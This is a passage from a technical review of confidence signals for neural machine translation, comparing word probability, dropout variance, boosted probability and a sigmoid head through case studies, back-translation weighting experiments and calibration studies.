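Word probability can also be bad at flagging mistakes because of how people summarise it. Fomicheva and colleagues show two English translations of Estonian sentences, which professional translators rated 62 and 1 out of 100. On their scale, 51 to 69 means a translation is understandable and conveys the overall meaning but has typos or grammatical errors, and 10 or less means it is incorrect.

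The better translation had an average log-probability of −0.50, and the nearly worthless one scored very slightly higher at −0.48. These correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.61 and 0.62.

The individual word probabilities were quite different. In the bad translation, they jumped up and down between neighbouring words. Common function words, such as articles and prepositions, had very high probabilities, while content words had low ones. The average doesn't show this pattern, because six tokens at 0.97 and two at 0.15 have almost the same average log-probability as eight tokens at 0.61. Sent-Std, the spread of the log-probabilities, is 0.81 in the first case and zero in the second.

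The simpler example Fomicheva and colleagues use to motivate Sent-Std doesn't quite work. They note that the probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 have the same mean as 0.5 and 0.5, but their sentence score, TP, averages log probabilities, so it already distinguishes the two pairs (−1.20 for the first and −0.69 for the second). The real Estonian pair is better evidence for their point.

The bad Estonian translation is fairly encouraging for flagging wrong words. It was rated 1, so many of its content words were presumably wrong, and those were the words with low probabilities. The opposite happened with Zhang Yan. However, function words are easy to predict in good translations too, and a content word often has several acceptable alternatives, so a cutoff that caught the bad content words here might also flag many good ones elsewhere.

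### What the model writes when parts of it are missing

Fomicheva and colleagues also print some of the translations the model produced with dropout on. One Estonian sentence means "Nile perch and kapenta are fished from Lake Tanganyika" (kapenta is a small freshwater fish). With dropout off, the model translated it as "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri."

Lining up the parts of the sentence shows which of them changed:

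| Version | Verb or opening | First fish | Second fish | Lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct meaning | are fished | Nile perch | kapenta | Tanganyika |
| Dropout off | There is | a silver thread | candle | Tanzeri |
| Dropout 1 | There will be | a silver thread | a penny | Tanzer |
| Dropout 2 | There is an attempt at | a silver greed | a carpenter | Tanzeri |
| Dropout 3 | There will be | a silver bullet | a candle | Tanzer |
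| Dropout 4 | The puzzle is being caught in | the chicken's gavel | the coffin | (missing) |

The model clearly had no stable translation for either fish. Oddly, the most garbled version is the only one with the right verb, "caught". The "attempt" in the second version probably comes from the same Estonian verb, which can mean to catch or to try.

For a good translation, dropout changed little. With dropout off, the model wrote "Then there may be a split between internal and external viewpoints." Two of the four dropout versions were identical. The other two began "Then, however," and one of them also replaced "split" with "gap". All four were acceptable translations.

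D-Lex-Sim, which measures how similar the dropout versions are to each other, would easily separate these two sentences. Right and wrong words are harder to separate. "Silver" is wrong and "split" is right, but each recurs in three of the four dropout versions. A rule that flagged words that rarely recur would therefore treat "silver" and "split" alike, although it would catch "thread" and "candle", which recur only once each.

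Omissions are another difficulty. The Estonian sentence contains a word for "however", which the ordinary translation left out and half of the dropout versions restored. The variation therefore pointed to a flaw in the good translation, but there was no written word to flag.

These rewrites are also only indirect evidence about the variance of a word's probability. When a thinned network produces "bullet" instead of "thread", the probability of "thread" has usually fallen relative to that of "bullet". If "thread" was already improbable, the fall would hardly change VAR. Fomicheva and colleagues also print only four dropout translations for each sentence, although they calculate their scores from 30 passes.

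### An Italian idiom, token by token

The example with the most usable numbers is the Google Maps question, where the model rendered "jump through extra hoops" as "devono fare un salto in più" ("must make an extra jump"). Sarti and colleagues print the surprisal variance of every token:

| Token | Quindi | perché | le | persone | devono | fare | un | sal | to | in | più |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
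| Surprisal variance | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The remaining tokens, which mean "to install Google Maps?", all have a value of 0.00.

The dropout signal did well here. The four highest tokens, "sal", "devono", "in" and "fare", all belong to the phrase that one editor replaced with the idiom about somersaults. Another editor also replaced the phrase, writing that people carry out further and superfluous steps. The highest value is on "sal", the start of the literal translation of "jump", and the second highest is on "devono" ("must"), which adds an obligation that isn't in the English. No token outside the phrase scored above 0.05.

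A surprisal variance of 0.59 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.77, so the probability of "sal" typically rose or fell by a factor of about two between passes. The factor for "devono" was slightly smaller.

But within the phrase, "Un", "to" and "più" scored no higher than many correct words. For comparison, Sarti and colleagues show scores from XCOMET-XL, a separate model trained on human error marks. Its estimated probability of an error was 0.81 for "salto" and between 0.51 and 0.76 for the other words in the phrase. These scores were more even across the phrase, but XCOMET-XL also gave 0.51 to "le" ("the"), which was correct.

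Sarti and colleagues do not print word probabilities for this sentence, so we can't tell whether plain word probability from one ordinary pass also picked out "sal" and "devono", or would have missed what the ten extra passes found. The variance does rule out that the model gave "sal" a probability near 1 in every pass, because ten surprisals can vary that much only if the geometric mean of the ten probabilities is about 0.8 or lower.

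### From pieces to words

The zero on "to" does not mean that the model was sure of "salto". It means that after writing "sal", the model was sure how to finish the word. The uncertainty about which word to use falls on the first piece, because every later piece takes the earlier ones as given. The product rule for sentences applies here too:

$$p(\text{salto}) = p(\text{sal}) \times p(\text{to} \mid \text{sal})$$

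The usual choices for a word score are the product of the piece probabilities, their mean, and the lowest of them. Three made-up words show how much the choice can matter:

| Word | Piece probabilities | Product | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, four pieces | 0.05, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Right, one piece | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Right, five pieces | 0.90 each | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

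The mean makes the wrong word look safer than the one-piece right word, because three high-probability pieces at the end offset the low probability of the first. The product avoids this and is the model's actual probability for the sequence of pieces, but it penalises words with many pieces. The five-piece word has a lower product than the one-piece word, even though the model gave each of its pieces a higher probability. This could cause false alarms on names and rare terms, which often need many pieces. Taking the lowest piece probability avoids both problems in this table. It also works better than always taking the first, since a model may get the stem right but the ending wrong.

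The surprisal variance of the whole word "salto" has to be computed from the individual passes, by adding the surprisals of "sal" and "to" within each pass and then taking the variance of the ten sums. The result is about 0.59 if the two pieces vary independently, but it could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.7 if they rise and fall together or in opposite directions, given the rounding of the printed values. Averaging the variances of the two pieces gives only about 0.30, which would rank "salto" below "devono" (0.41), while taking the higher of the two gives 0.59 and ranks it above. For the probability variance behind VAR, the piece probabilities have to be multiplied within each pass before taking the variance.

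Sarti and colleagues label each token separately, which avoids combining scores. A token counts as wrong if an editor changed even one of its characters. Replacing "salto" therefore made both "sal" and "to" wrong, and "to" was almost impossible to detect. If "salto" were the only error in the sentence, with "sal" ranked first of 16 tokens and "to" ranked last, the average precision would be 0.56, even though a user who saw "sal" highlighted would have found the mistake. Plain word probability has the same problem, so the labelling lowers the scores of both signals without necessarily favouring either.

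Wang and colleagues also split their text into pieces. They define one confidence value for each token and don't describe combining the pieces into words, so some of the "words" in their case study may be fragments like "sal".

### How far a chosen example can go

One example can disprove a universal rule. The Zhang Yan sentence shows that the model does not always give a wrong word a low probability, and the Italian sentence shows that dropout variance can peak on a mistake. These examples also reveal details that an average score would hide, like the near-zero score on the second half of a wrong word.

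Case studies can't establish how often one signal catches an error that the other misses, because authors pick examples to illustrate a point. If 200 translations had one wrong word each, and variance and probability each caught 60% of the errors independently, variance would catch about 48 errors that probability missed, and the reverse would happen in about 48 other translations. A case study needs only one such example, so an author could support either conclusion. Even if variance were clearly the worse signal, catching 40% of errors against 70% for probability, it would still catch about 24 that probability missed. Real signals overlap more than this, which would leave fewer such examples.

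Wang and colleagues do not say how they chose their sentence. Theirs is the only one of these examples that compares word probability with a dropout variance on the same words, so the others can't make up for its missing numbers. Their description also leaves out the words that were translated correctly. This matters because a measure that gave low confidence to half the sentence, errors included, would be useless for finding the errors.

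Lu and colleagues labelled the words of 200 Chinese–English translations by hand and found overconfidence in 35.8% of the errors, so Zhang Yan was not an isolated case. Wang and colleagues never counted errors in this way. Their broader case for variance came from training, where weighting the data by VAR or CEV improved a translation model and weighting it by PTP or EXP made it worse.

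## Training experiments: weighting synthetic data by confidence

These training results are the strongest evidence Wang and colleagues offer for variance, but they are indirect. The researchers used each signal to set how much a new translation model learned from machine-written sentences, then measured how well that model translated.

### Back-translation

A translation model learns from pairs of sentences that people have translated. Such pairs are scarce for most languages, but text in a single language is much easier to find. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, proposed using this text through back-translation. To improve an English–German system, they had a German–English system translate German sentences into English and added the resulting pairs to the training data. Only the English side is synthetic, so the new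 system still learns its German from text that people wrote.

The method raised their English–German scores by 2.8 to 3.4 points of BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how many words and short phrases a system's translations share with human ones. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, still describes back-translation as a standard technique.

Mistakes in the synthetic sentences can teach the new model false equivalents. In the earlier example about Lake Tanganyika, the model translated an Estonian sentence into English and wrote "a silver thread" in place of Nile perch. If a developer used that back-translation to train an English–Estonian system, the system would learn to translate "silver thread" as the Estonian for Nile perch. Wang and colleagues found that adding synthetic data helped at first, but adding more lowered BLEU. When they weighted the data by confidence, BLEU continued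 to rise.

### Turning confidence into a weight

For their Chinese–English experiment, Wang and colleagues had 1.25 million human-translated sentence pairs and a pool of 10 million English sentences. They trained an English–Chinese model on the pairs and used it to translate sentences from the pool into Chinese. They then ran twenty dropout passes over each translation to calculate its confidence scores. Finally, they trained a Chinese–English model on both the human and synthetic pairs. For this model they used the smaller of the two standard sizes of the Transformer, the usual network design for translation.

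The sentence-level score multiplies the loss of each synthetic pair. With x for a human-written source sentence, x̂ for a synthetic one, y for the target sentence and C for the confidence in x̂, the training loss is:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{human}} \log P(y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_{\text{synthetic}} C(\hat{x})\,\log P(y \mid \hat{x})$$

A pair with C = 0.5 has half as much influence on training as a human-translated pair, which always has a weight of 1.

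Word-level scores can't enter the loss in the same way, because the loss has a term for each word of the target sentence, and the doubtful words are in the source. Wang and colleagues therefore multiply each source word's attention weight by its confidence. Attention combines information from the source words as a weighted average, with weights that add up to one. If a source word has an attention weight of 0.30 and a confidence of 0.50, its new weight is 0.15. The printed formula does not rescale the new weights to add up to one.

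The scores on the development set, which the researchers used to compare versions of their method, were as follows:

| Training data and weighting | BLEU | Change from no weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations only | 45.05 | −1.18 |
| With synthetic data, weighted by EXP | 45.22 | −1.01 |
| With synthetic data, weighted by PTP | 45.41 | −0.82 |
| With synthetic data, no weighting | 46.23 | 0 |
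| CEV, sentence level only | 46.42 | +0.19 |
| VAR | 46.77 | +0.54 |
| CEV, word level only | 46.98 | +0.75 |
| CEV, both levels | 47.05 | +0.82 |

CEV scores 47.05 both in the comparison of the four measures and in the test of both levels together, so PTP, EXP and VAR were probably also applied at both levels. Wang and colleagues chose the exponents α and β by experiment, which could inflate the scores of VAR and CEV on the development set. But CEV also improved results on new text, raising BLEU from 44.76 to 45.72 across the five test sets combined.

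For English–German, they also compared CEV with a trained quality estimator. The estimator learned from 2.09 million sentence pairs and about 25,000 post-edited translations, whereas CEV needed no labelled data. They tested both on synthetic sentences from beam search and on sentences from sampling, in which the model draws each word at random according to its probability. These are the BLEU scores on all the English–German data combined:

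| Source of synthetic sentences | No weighting | Trained estimator | CEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 27.04 | 28.18 | 28.28 |
| Sampling | 27.70 | 27.87 | 28.15 |

Training on human translations alone gave 26.31. CEV was at least as useful as the trained estimator for weighting training data, although its 0.10 lead with beam search is too small to mean much. Wang and colleagues did not include PTP or EXP in this comparison.

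### Did probability weighting just discard the data?

Wang and colleagues conclude from the PTP and EXP results that translation probabilities cannot help a model handle synthetic data. A simpler explanation for these results is that the sentence-level PTP, as printed, does not correct for length. A 25-token sentence with a typical probability of 0.6 per token would have a PTP of only 0.6²⁵, or about 0.000003, so its weight in the loss would be about 350,000 times smaller than that of a human-translated pair.

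With weights like these, the model would learn almost nothing from most synthetic sentences, however good they were. As expected, its BLEU score is close to that of a model trained only on human translations. Synthetic data added 1.18 points without weights, but only 0.36 with PTP and 0.17 with EXP. Very short sentences would keep some weight, since four tokens at 0.8 each still give 0.41, and this might explain the remaining gain.

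Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2019) describe the same problem in *Language Model-Driven Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*. Sentence probabilities differ exponentially, so a few sentences with high weights dominate training. To correct this, they took the logarithm of each weight, shifted the results to have a mean of zero, and mapped them into the range from 0 to 1.

The sentence-level variance measures have the opposite problem. The variance of 20 probabilities can be at most 19 times the square of their mean, so the variance-to-mean ratio can be at most 19 times the mean. For the 25-token sentence, that limit is less than 0.0001, so CEV cannot fall below 0.999. Almost every long sentence would keep its full weight, whether or not it contained errors, which fits the small gain of 0.19 from sentence-level CEV. The sentence-level experiment may therefore have compared deleting the synthetic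 data with using it unweighted.

This explanation is an inference from the printed formulas, and the software may have worked differently. The instructions published with Wang and colleagues' code list output files for the sentence-level mean, variance and variance-to-mean ratio, but they don't mention a correction for length.

Word-level weights avoid the long product and produced most of the gain from CEV, but their scale matters too. The ten word probabilities in the German example average 0.60, so if a network spread its attention evenly over those words, PTP would reduce the total attention from 1 to 0.60. "Laid", a good translation with a probability of 0.10, would lose 90% of its influence. VAR removes at most 44% of a word's influence, and usually far less.

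Wang and colleagues could have adjusted PTP with an exponent, as they did with VAR and CEV. Raising the probabilities to the power of 0.2 would turn 0.10 into 0.63 and 0.95 into 0.99, narrowing the gap between them without changing the ranking of the words. They report no such test, and no result for word-level PTP on its own. Without these, we can't tell whether the poor BLEU scores come from a bad ranking of words or a bad choice of scale.

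The gain from CEV might also come from weighting only the synthetic sentences, which could help the model tell them apart from real ones. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) reports that explicit tags on synthetic sentences improve training for this reason. However, this is unlikely to explain why CEV did better than PTP, because PTP would make the two kinds of sentence much easier to tell apart, and it lowered BLEU.

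Other experiments suggest probability can be a harmless or even useful weight when its scale is reasonable. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Joint Training for Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, weighted synthetic pairs by normalised translation probabilities. BLEU rose by 0.23 to 0.40 in all four translation directions they tested, for example from 37.83 to 38.23 for Chinese–English. They also trained on several candidate translations of each sentence, so the weights may not account for all of the improvement.

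Dou, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2020), in *Dynamic Data Selection and Weighting for Iterative Back-Translation*, had less success with a related weight. They compared the scores that the forward and backward models gave to the same sentence pair, and gave the pair less weight when the scores disagreed. BLEU changed by between −0.28 and +0.05, so the weighting did not help, but the largest drop was much smaller than the 0.8 to 1.0 that Wang and colleagues saw.

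A cutoff avoids the problem of scale, because every sentence that passes it keeps its full weight. *Bemba Speech Translation* (2025) used the translation model's own scores to filter synthetic sentences in Bemba, a language of Zambia. After reading samples, the researchers discarded everything that scored below 0.77, which reduced 85,000 segments to 20,000. They don't report a comparison with the unfiltered data, so the paper shows that people still rely on such scores, but not whether the filtering helped.

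### From BLEU back to wrong words

Even a fair comparison of the weights would not directly measure error detection, because some mistakes in a synthetic source do little damage to training. If the German sentence about the court becomes "She laid the file on the bank before the dish", the new English–German model learns to translate "dish" as *Gericht* and "bank" as *Bank*, which are correct translations in other contexts. An annotator would mark both English words as errors, but they might barely affect the training results. The Estonian fish error is worse, because "silver thread" never means Nile perch.

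Sennrich and colleagues measured how much the quality of back-translation matters. They translated the same German text into English with three systems and trained an English–German model on each version. The German–English systems had BLEU scores of 22.3, 25.0 and 28.3, and the resulting English–German models scored 26.0, 26.5 and 26.6. Improving the back-translation system by six points therefore raised the final model's score by only 0.6. CEV gained more than 0.6 points on Chinese–English by making mostly small changes to attention weights. The two experiments used different languages and amounts of data, but the comparison makes it doubtful that suppressing wrong words explains all of CEV's gain.

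Worse synthetic sentences can even produce a better model. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) found that sampled translations were often less faithful than those from beam search and sometimes contained words with no counterpart in the original. Yet they were more useful for training, partly because they were more varied. Without weighting, Wang and colleagues also got slightly better results from sampling. In *On Synthetic Data for Back Translation* (2023), Xu, Ruan and colleagues concluded that the benefit depends on the synthetic data's quality and what they call its importance.

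If CEV worked by suppressing errors, one would expect it to help most with the noisier sampled data. Dou and colleagues saw this pattern with a weight based on how similarly their two models represented the source and target sentences. It added 0.89 BLEU with sampled data but only 0.12 with beam search. For CEV the pattern was reversed:

| Task | Gain with beam search | Gain with sampling |
|---|---|---|
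| Chinese–English | +0.96 | +0.41 |
| English–German | +1.24 | +0.45 |

The way variance is calculated may be responsible, because sampling sometimes picks very improbable words and CEV hardly penalises them. The invented word D, for example, had a CEV of 0.985, so it would keep nearly all its attention. Alternatively, the sampled data may have had less room for improvement, since they were already slightly more useful than the beam-search data. In Dou and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, unweighted sampling gave clearly worse results than beam search.

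Training scores are also an imprecise way to compare good signals of translation quality. *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM* (2026) used three trained quality estimators to filter synthetic translations from English into African languages. Filtering beat random selection in nearly all cases, but the effect was moderate, and no estimator was best in every case.

### Self-paced learning

Two later methods used dropout confidence to train models on human translations, without any back-translation. The scores have a different meaning here because the target words are presumably right. A low score suggests that the model has not yet learned to predict them.

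Wan, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Paced Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, gave more weight to words and sentences the model was already confident about. They ran five dropout passes during training and calculated confidence with the VAR formula, again with an exponent of 2. The printed formula uses the variance of probabilities, but according to a footnote the software used negative log-probabilities, so the signal was the variance of surprisal.

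They also prevented extreme weights. The software scaled the confidence scores to lie between 0 and 1 and passed them through a softmax, so the largest weight in a batch could be at most e, or about 2.7, times the smallest. The smaller of the two standard Transformer sizes improved on all three tasks:

| Task | Ordinary training | Self-paced learning |
|---|---|---|
| English–Vietnamese | 30.05 | 31.21 |
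| English–German | 27.90 | 28.87 |
| Chinese–English | 24.11 | 24.86 |

Wan and colleagues trained each model five times, and the BLEU scores had standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.25 across runs. If the 2019 experiments varied as much, the gain of 0.19 from sentence-level CEV and CEV's lead of 0.28 over VAR could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the probability and variance measures could not. The self-paced results show that variance can be a useful training weight, but not that it is better than word probability, which Wan and colleagues did not try.

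### Confidence-aware scheduled sampling

*Confidence-Aware Scheduled Sampling for Neural Machine Translation* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2021) compares the signals directly. In ordinary training, the decoder predicts each word from the correct previous words, but in use it relies on its own previous words, which may be wrong. Scheduled sampling prepares the model for this by replacing some of the correct words with the model's predictions during training. Liu and colleagues replaced words only where the model's confidence was above a cutoff.

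They tried word probability and the mean and variance from five dropout passes, and reported BLEU on an English–German development set:

| Confidence signal | BLEU | Training cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 27.10 | 1× |
| Word probability | 28.15 | 1.3× |
| Expected probability | 28.15 | 2.7× |
| Probability variance | 28.20 | 2.7× |

Dropout variance did not keep its advantage over word probability in training. Its lead of 0.05 is smaller than the normal difference between two runs of the same model, and using variance doubled the computation needed for training. Liu and colleagues used word probability for the rest of their experiments.

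This comparison is fairer to word probability than the 2019 experiment, because a cutoff doesn't turn small probabilities into tiny weights. But the result may not reflect how well a signal ranks words. Liu and colleagues chose a cutoff of 0.9 for word probability. If they applied the same cutoff to the variance score, which is one minus the variance, nearly every word would have passed. Even a word with a probability of 0.80 in three passes and 0.20 in the other two would score 0.91. The two signals would then have selected very different sets of words and still produced almost the same BLEU.

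Liu and colleagues also re-ran self-paced learning, with its variance-based weights, on three test sets. It scored 28.85 on English–German, 25.56 on Chinese–English and 41.12 on English–French. Their own method, which uses word probability as the signal, scored 28.80, 25.95 and 41.19. It did better on Chinese–English and about as well on the other two, though the methods differ in more than the signal.

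## Calibration studies: how often a probable word is a correct word

A signal can be a useful training weight without being good at picking out wrong words. Calibration studies test this more directly by counting how often words of a given probability are correct. In a well-calibrated model, the share of correct words matches the probability. *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (Kumar and Sarawagi, 2019) gives the example of 1,000 predictions with probabilities around 0.99, of which about 990 should be right.

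The studies below test only word probability. Dropout variance is not a predicted success rate, since a VAR score of 0.98 does not mean the word has a 98% chance of being right.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N tokens into M bins by probability. For each bin they compute the average probability (conf) and the share of correct tokens (acc), then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of tokens $n_m$:

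$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

An invented example with 100 tokens and two bins:

| Tokens in bin | Average probability | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20, or 0.095, which some papers print as 9.5. The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second. These errors would offset each other if they fell in the same bin, so the ECE depends on how many bins the researcher chooses. According to *V-ECE* (2026), the measure also tends to overstate the true error. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that when most answers are right, uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE, which makes a poor signal look good. The same could happen in translation,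 since most words in a modern translation are right.

### Three studies with three different tests

Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, concluded that translation models are well calibrated at the token level. They based this on word frequencies and did not compute an ECE. In translations sampled from an English–French model, all but very rare words appeared about as often as in human translations. They also chose ten words and replaced each occurrence in the training data with one of two stand-ins, at a fixed rate. A model trained on the altered data reproduced those rates when sampled.

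A model can produce a word at the right overall rate and still give it bad probabilities in individual sentences. Suppose the German word *Bank* means "bench" in half of its uses, and a model gives "bench" a probability of 0.9 in half of all uses, picked at random, and 0.1 in the rest. The model will write "bench" at the right overall rate, but when it gives "bench" a probability of 0.9, the word will be correct only half the time.

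In a second test, Ott and colleagues added up the model's probabilities for 200 likely translations of each sentence and checked how often the human reference was among them. The total probability closely matched that frequency. But the model spread its probability too thinly over whole sentences. Pairs of French translations sampled from the model for the same sentence had an average BLEU of 28.6 when compared with each other, against 44.5 for pairs of human translations.

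Kumar and Sarawagi measured token-level calibration in six already-trained models, five recurrent networks and one Transformer. They gave each model the reference translation up to a given point and compared its prediction with the next reference token. The calibration errors ranged from 2.9 to 9.8 on the 100-point scale. In the worst-calibrated model, for English–Vietnamese, predictions with an average probability of 0.98 were right 82% of the time.

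Their version of ECE covers every vocabulary entry, weighted by its probability, rather than just the top one. The example they use to justify this contains an arithmetic error. For probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, with the first token correct, their formula gives 0.50, not the printed 0.42. It gives the same value for the distribution they meant to show was worse.

The end-of-sentence token was especially badly calibrated. When one English–German model gave it a probability between 0.90 and 0.95, the token was correct only 60% of the time. This miscalibration matters for translations that stop too early, but no one would flag that token as a wrong word.

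Kumar and Sarawagi also tested an English–French model from the toolkit that Ott and colleagues had used, and found it well calibrated. The two studies therefore agree about this model, though they disagree about translation models in general. Kumar and Sarawagi left the reason for the difference open.

In *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2020) found that the same Transformer had an English–German expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.39 when they fed it the reference translation and 15.83 when it translated on its own. They cite Kumar and Sarawagi as having found good calibration in the first condition, but Kumar and Sarawagi's paper reports surprisingly poor calibration there.

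| | Text before the scored token | What counts as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ott and colleagues | the model's own samples | overall word frequencies match | close match |
| Kumar and Sarawagi | reference translation | same token as the reference | ECE 2.9 to 9.8 |
| Wang, Tu and colleagues | reference translation | same token as the reference | ECE 1.39 |
| Wang, Tu and colleagues | the model's own translation | token aligns with a match in the reference | ECE 15.83 |

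### Why calibration worsens when the model translates alone

Wang, Tu and colleagues attribute the jump from 1.39 to 15.83 to exposure bias, the mismatch between training and use that scheduled sampling is meant to reduce.

Ott and colleagues describe an extreme case. In 1% to 2% of their training pairs, the "translation" mostly copied the source sentence. Their English–French model gave the first copied word a very low probability, but after three copied words it gave the next one a probability close to 1. Every word of the English output is wrong as French, but word probability would flag only the first few.

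But Wang, Tu and colleagues also changed the definition of a correct token. The model's translation can differ from the reference in length and order, so they aligned the two with software and counted every word that needed editing as wrong. This penalises good translations that use different words from the reference.

The German example shows how much the rule matters. Its ten word probabilities average 0.60. Six of the ten words match the reference, so by that measure the model's average confidence equals its accuracy. But only two words are real errors, and counting the other eight as correct makes the model underconfident by 0.20. In Ueffing and Ney's older data, more lenient matching alone raised the share of correct words by almost 12 points, close to the 14-point jump in ECE.

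Human labels avoid this problem. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) used error spans that annotators marked in translations by two large language models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, from English into five languages. The ECE of word probability was 0.15 for Aya23 and 0.10 for Llama3-70B, similar to the 2020 result. Where Llama3-70B's probabilities were off, they were too low, whereas in the 2020 English–German experiments overestimation was far more common than underestimation.

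The comparison suggests that some of the overconfidence measured in 2020 came from counting good words as errors, but it does not isolate the effect of the labels because the models and languages also differ.

### A hand count of 200 translations

Lu and colleagues also worked without reference translations, counting right and wrong words in Chinese–English translations by hand. They found that 35.8% of the wrong words had high probabilities and 24.9% of the right words had low ones.

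The paper gives no cutoff between "high" and "low" probability. It shows the two distributions of probabilities and shades the overconfident and underconfident parts. A different cutoff would lower one of the two percentages and raise the other, so they can't be compared with counts from other studies.

If a single cutoff produced both figures, flagging every low-probability word would catch 64.2% of the errors. In 1,000 words with 100 errors, this would produce 64 correct flags and about 224 false ones, so only 22% of the flags would be right. Lu and colleagues' separate detection test on 250 other sentences does not depend on one cutoff.

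The labelling rule could also affect the 24.9%. Lu and colleagues marked only definite mistakes as wrong and "overlooked" doubtful words. If that means they counted doubtful words as right, some of the seemingly underconfident predictions may have been poor translations.

### When several words are right

A correct word can have a low probability because other words would also be correct. Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Are Generative Models Underconfident?*, tested this explanation with Whisper, a speech model that can both transcribe and translate. A recording has essentially one correct transcription but many correct translations. When Whisper transcribed, most of the tokens it chose had probabilities close to 1. When it translated the same test set, the probabilities were much more spread out, and several tokens often shared most of the total probability.

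Dinh and Niehues (2026), in *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity*, give examples from German–English translation. In one, the model correctly translated *Kurze Notiz* ("short note") as "Brief note". It had given "Brief" a probability of 0.19, compared with 0.40 for "Short", 0.34 for "A" and 0.04 for "Quick". A cutoff of 0.2 would flag "Brief" as a likely error.

Training produces this pattern. Suppose *Ich werde anfangen* appears twice in the data, once as "I will begin" and once as "I will start". Each example trains the model to assign a probability of 1 to one word and 0 to the other. The total loss is lowest when each word gets 0.5, and the softmax could not give both a high probability.

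A model can be underconfident in this way and still be well calibrated against references. If half of all translators write "begin", a probability of 0.5 correctly predicts how often references will contain it, but is much too low for the chance that "begin" is an acceptable translation.

### Boosted probability

Dinh and Niehues' 2025 remedy gives a token credit for its plausible alternatives. They first named the score Dominant Mass Probability and later BoostedProb. It needs only the probabilities from one ordinary pass:

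1. Sort the vocabulary by probability, from $p_{(1)}$ down.
2. Look for large drops between neighbours, where $p_{(i)} - p_{(i+1)}$ exceeds both a fixed share x of $p_{(i)}$ and a minimum ε.
3. Cut the list at the last large drop, c. The tokens above the cut are dominant.
4. If the written token is dominant, its score is the sum of all the dominant probabilities. Otherwise it keeps its own probability.

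$$\text{score}(w_{(i)}) = \begin{cases} \sum_{j=1}^{c} p_{(j)} & \text{if } i \le c \\ p_{(i)} & \text{if } i > c \end{cases}$$

For text translation they used x = 30% and ε = 0.1. In the "Brief note" example, the last large drop is from 0.19 to 0.04, so "Short", "A" and "Brief" are dominant. The score of "Brief" rises from 0.19 to 0.93.

The rule works less well when the probability is spread over many words. In another German example, the model wrote "Switch" with a probability of 0.05, while "Proceed", "Continue", "Move", "Go" and "Advance" each had between 0.08 and 0.12. No two of these probabilities differ by more than 0.1, so "Switch" would probably keep its low score.

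To test the score on individual words, Dinh and Niehues had two models force-decode other systems' English–German translations, in which people had marked each word OK or BAD. They report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for flags no better than chance and 1 for perfect flags:

| Signal | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Word probability | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Output entropy | −0.005 | 0.001 |
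| Boosted probability | 0.134 | 0.156 |

A quality estimator trained on human labels reached 0.165. Boosting therefore closed most of the gap between the large model's word probability and this estimator, although all these scores are low.

Entropy failed completely, probably because it ignores which token is in the text, a serious weakness when a model scores a translation it didn't produce. When Marashian and colleagues had each model score its own translations, entropy found errors about as well as word probability.

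Dinh and Niehues report larger gains at sentence level, where the correlation with quality, averaged over translation and other tasks, rose by 0.208. That comparison is less fair because their baseline multiplies the token probabilities without correcting for length, while they describe the boosted sentence score as an average over tokens.

Boosting can raise a score but never lower it, so it leaves confident mistakes undetected and can make other mistakes look confident too. For a Chinese sentence about trains and cars, the smallest Whisper model wrote "There we have it." After "There we", its dominant tokens were "are", "have" and "go", which are all common in English but unrelated to the source, and boosting made the invented sentence look more likely to be correct.

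The same could happen when a model splits probability between two different meanings. If "bank" has a probability of 0.50 and "bench" 0.40, the boosted score of "bank" is 0.90, as if the two were synonyms. Dropout variance might distinguish synonyms from competing meanings.

### The sigmoid head

The 2026 method changes how the model produces its scores. Dinh and Niehues add a second output layer to a finished translation model, whose existing weights stay fixed. The original layer still writes the translation, and the new one only judges it. For each vocabulary entry v, the new layer computes a raw score $z_v$ and passes it through a sigmoid function:

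$$q_v = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_v}}$$

Each result lies between 0 and 1, but the results need not add up to one, so "begin" and "start" can both score 0.95. Training uses the same texts as before, with no human quality labels. At each step, the reference token $y^*$ is the positive example, and ten other tokens, the set $\mathcal{N}$, are negative examples:

$$L = -\log q_{y^*} - \sum_{v \in \mathcal{N}} \log(1 - q_v)$$

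Dinh and Niehues use the dominant-token rule from 2025 to exclude likely alternatives from the negative examples. Otherwise, "start" would count as a negative example whenever the reference had "begin", and its score would fall even with the sigmoid.

They tested several ways of choosing the negatives for English–German. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each sentence score and the rating from XCOMET, used here with reference translations:

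| Score | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Word probability | 0.199 | 0.165 |
| Boosted probability | 0.367 | 0.291 |
| Sigmoid head, random negatives | 0.163 | 0.209 |
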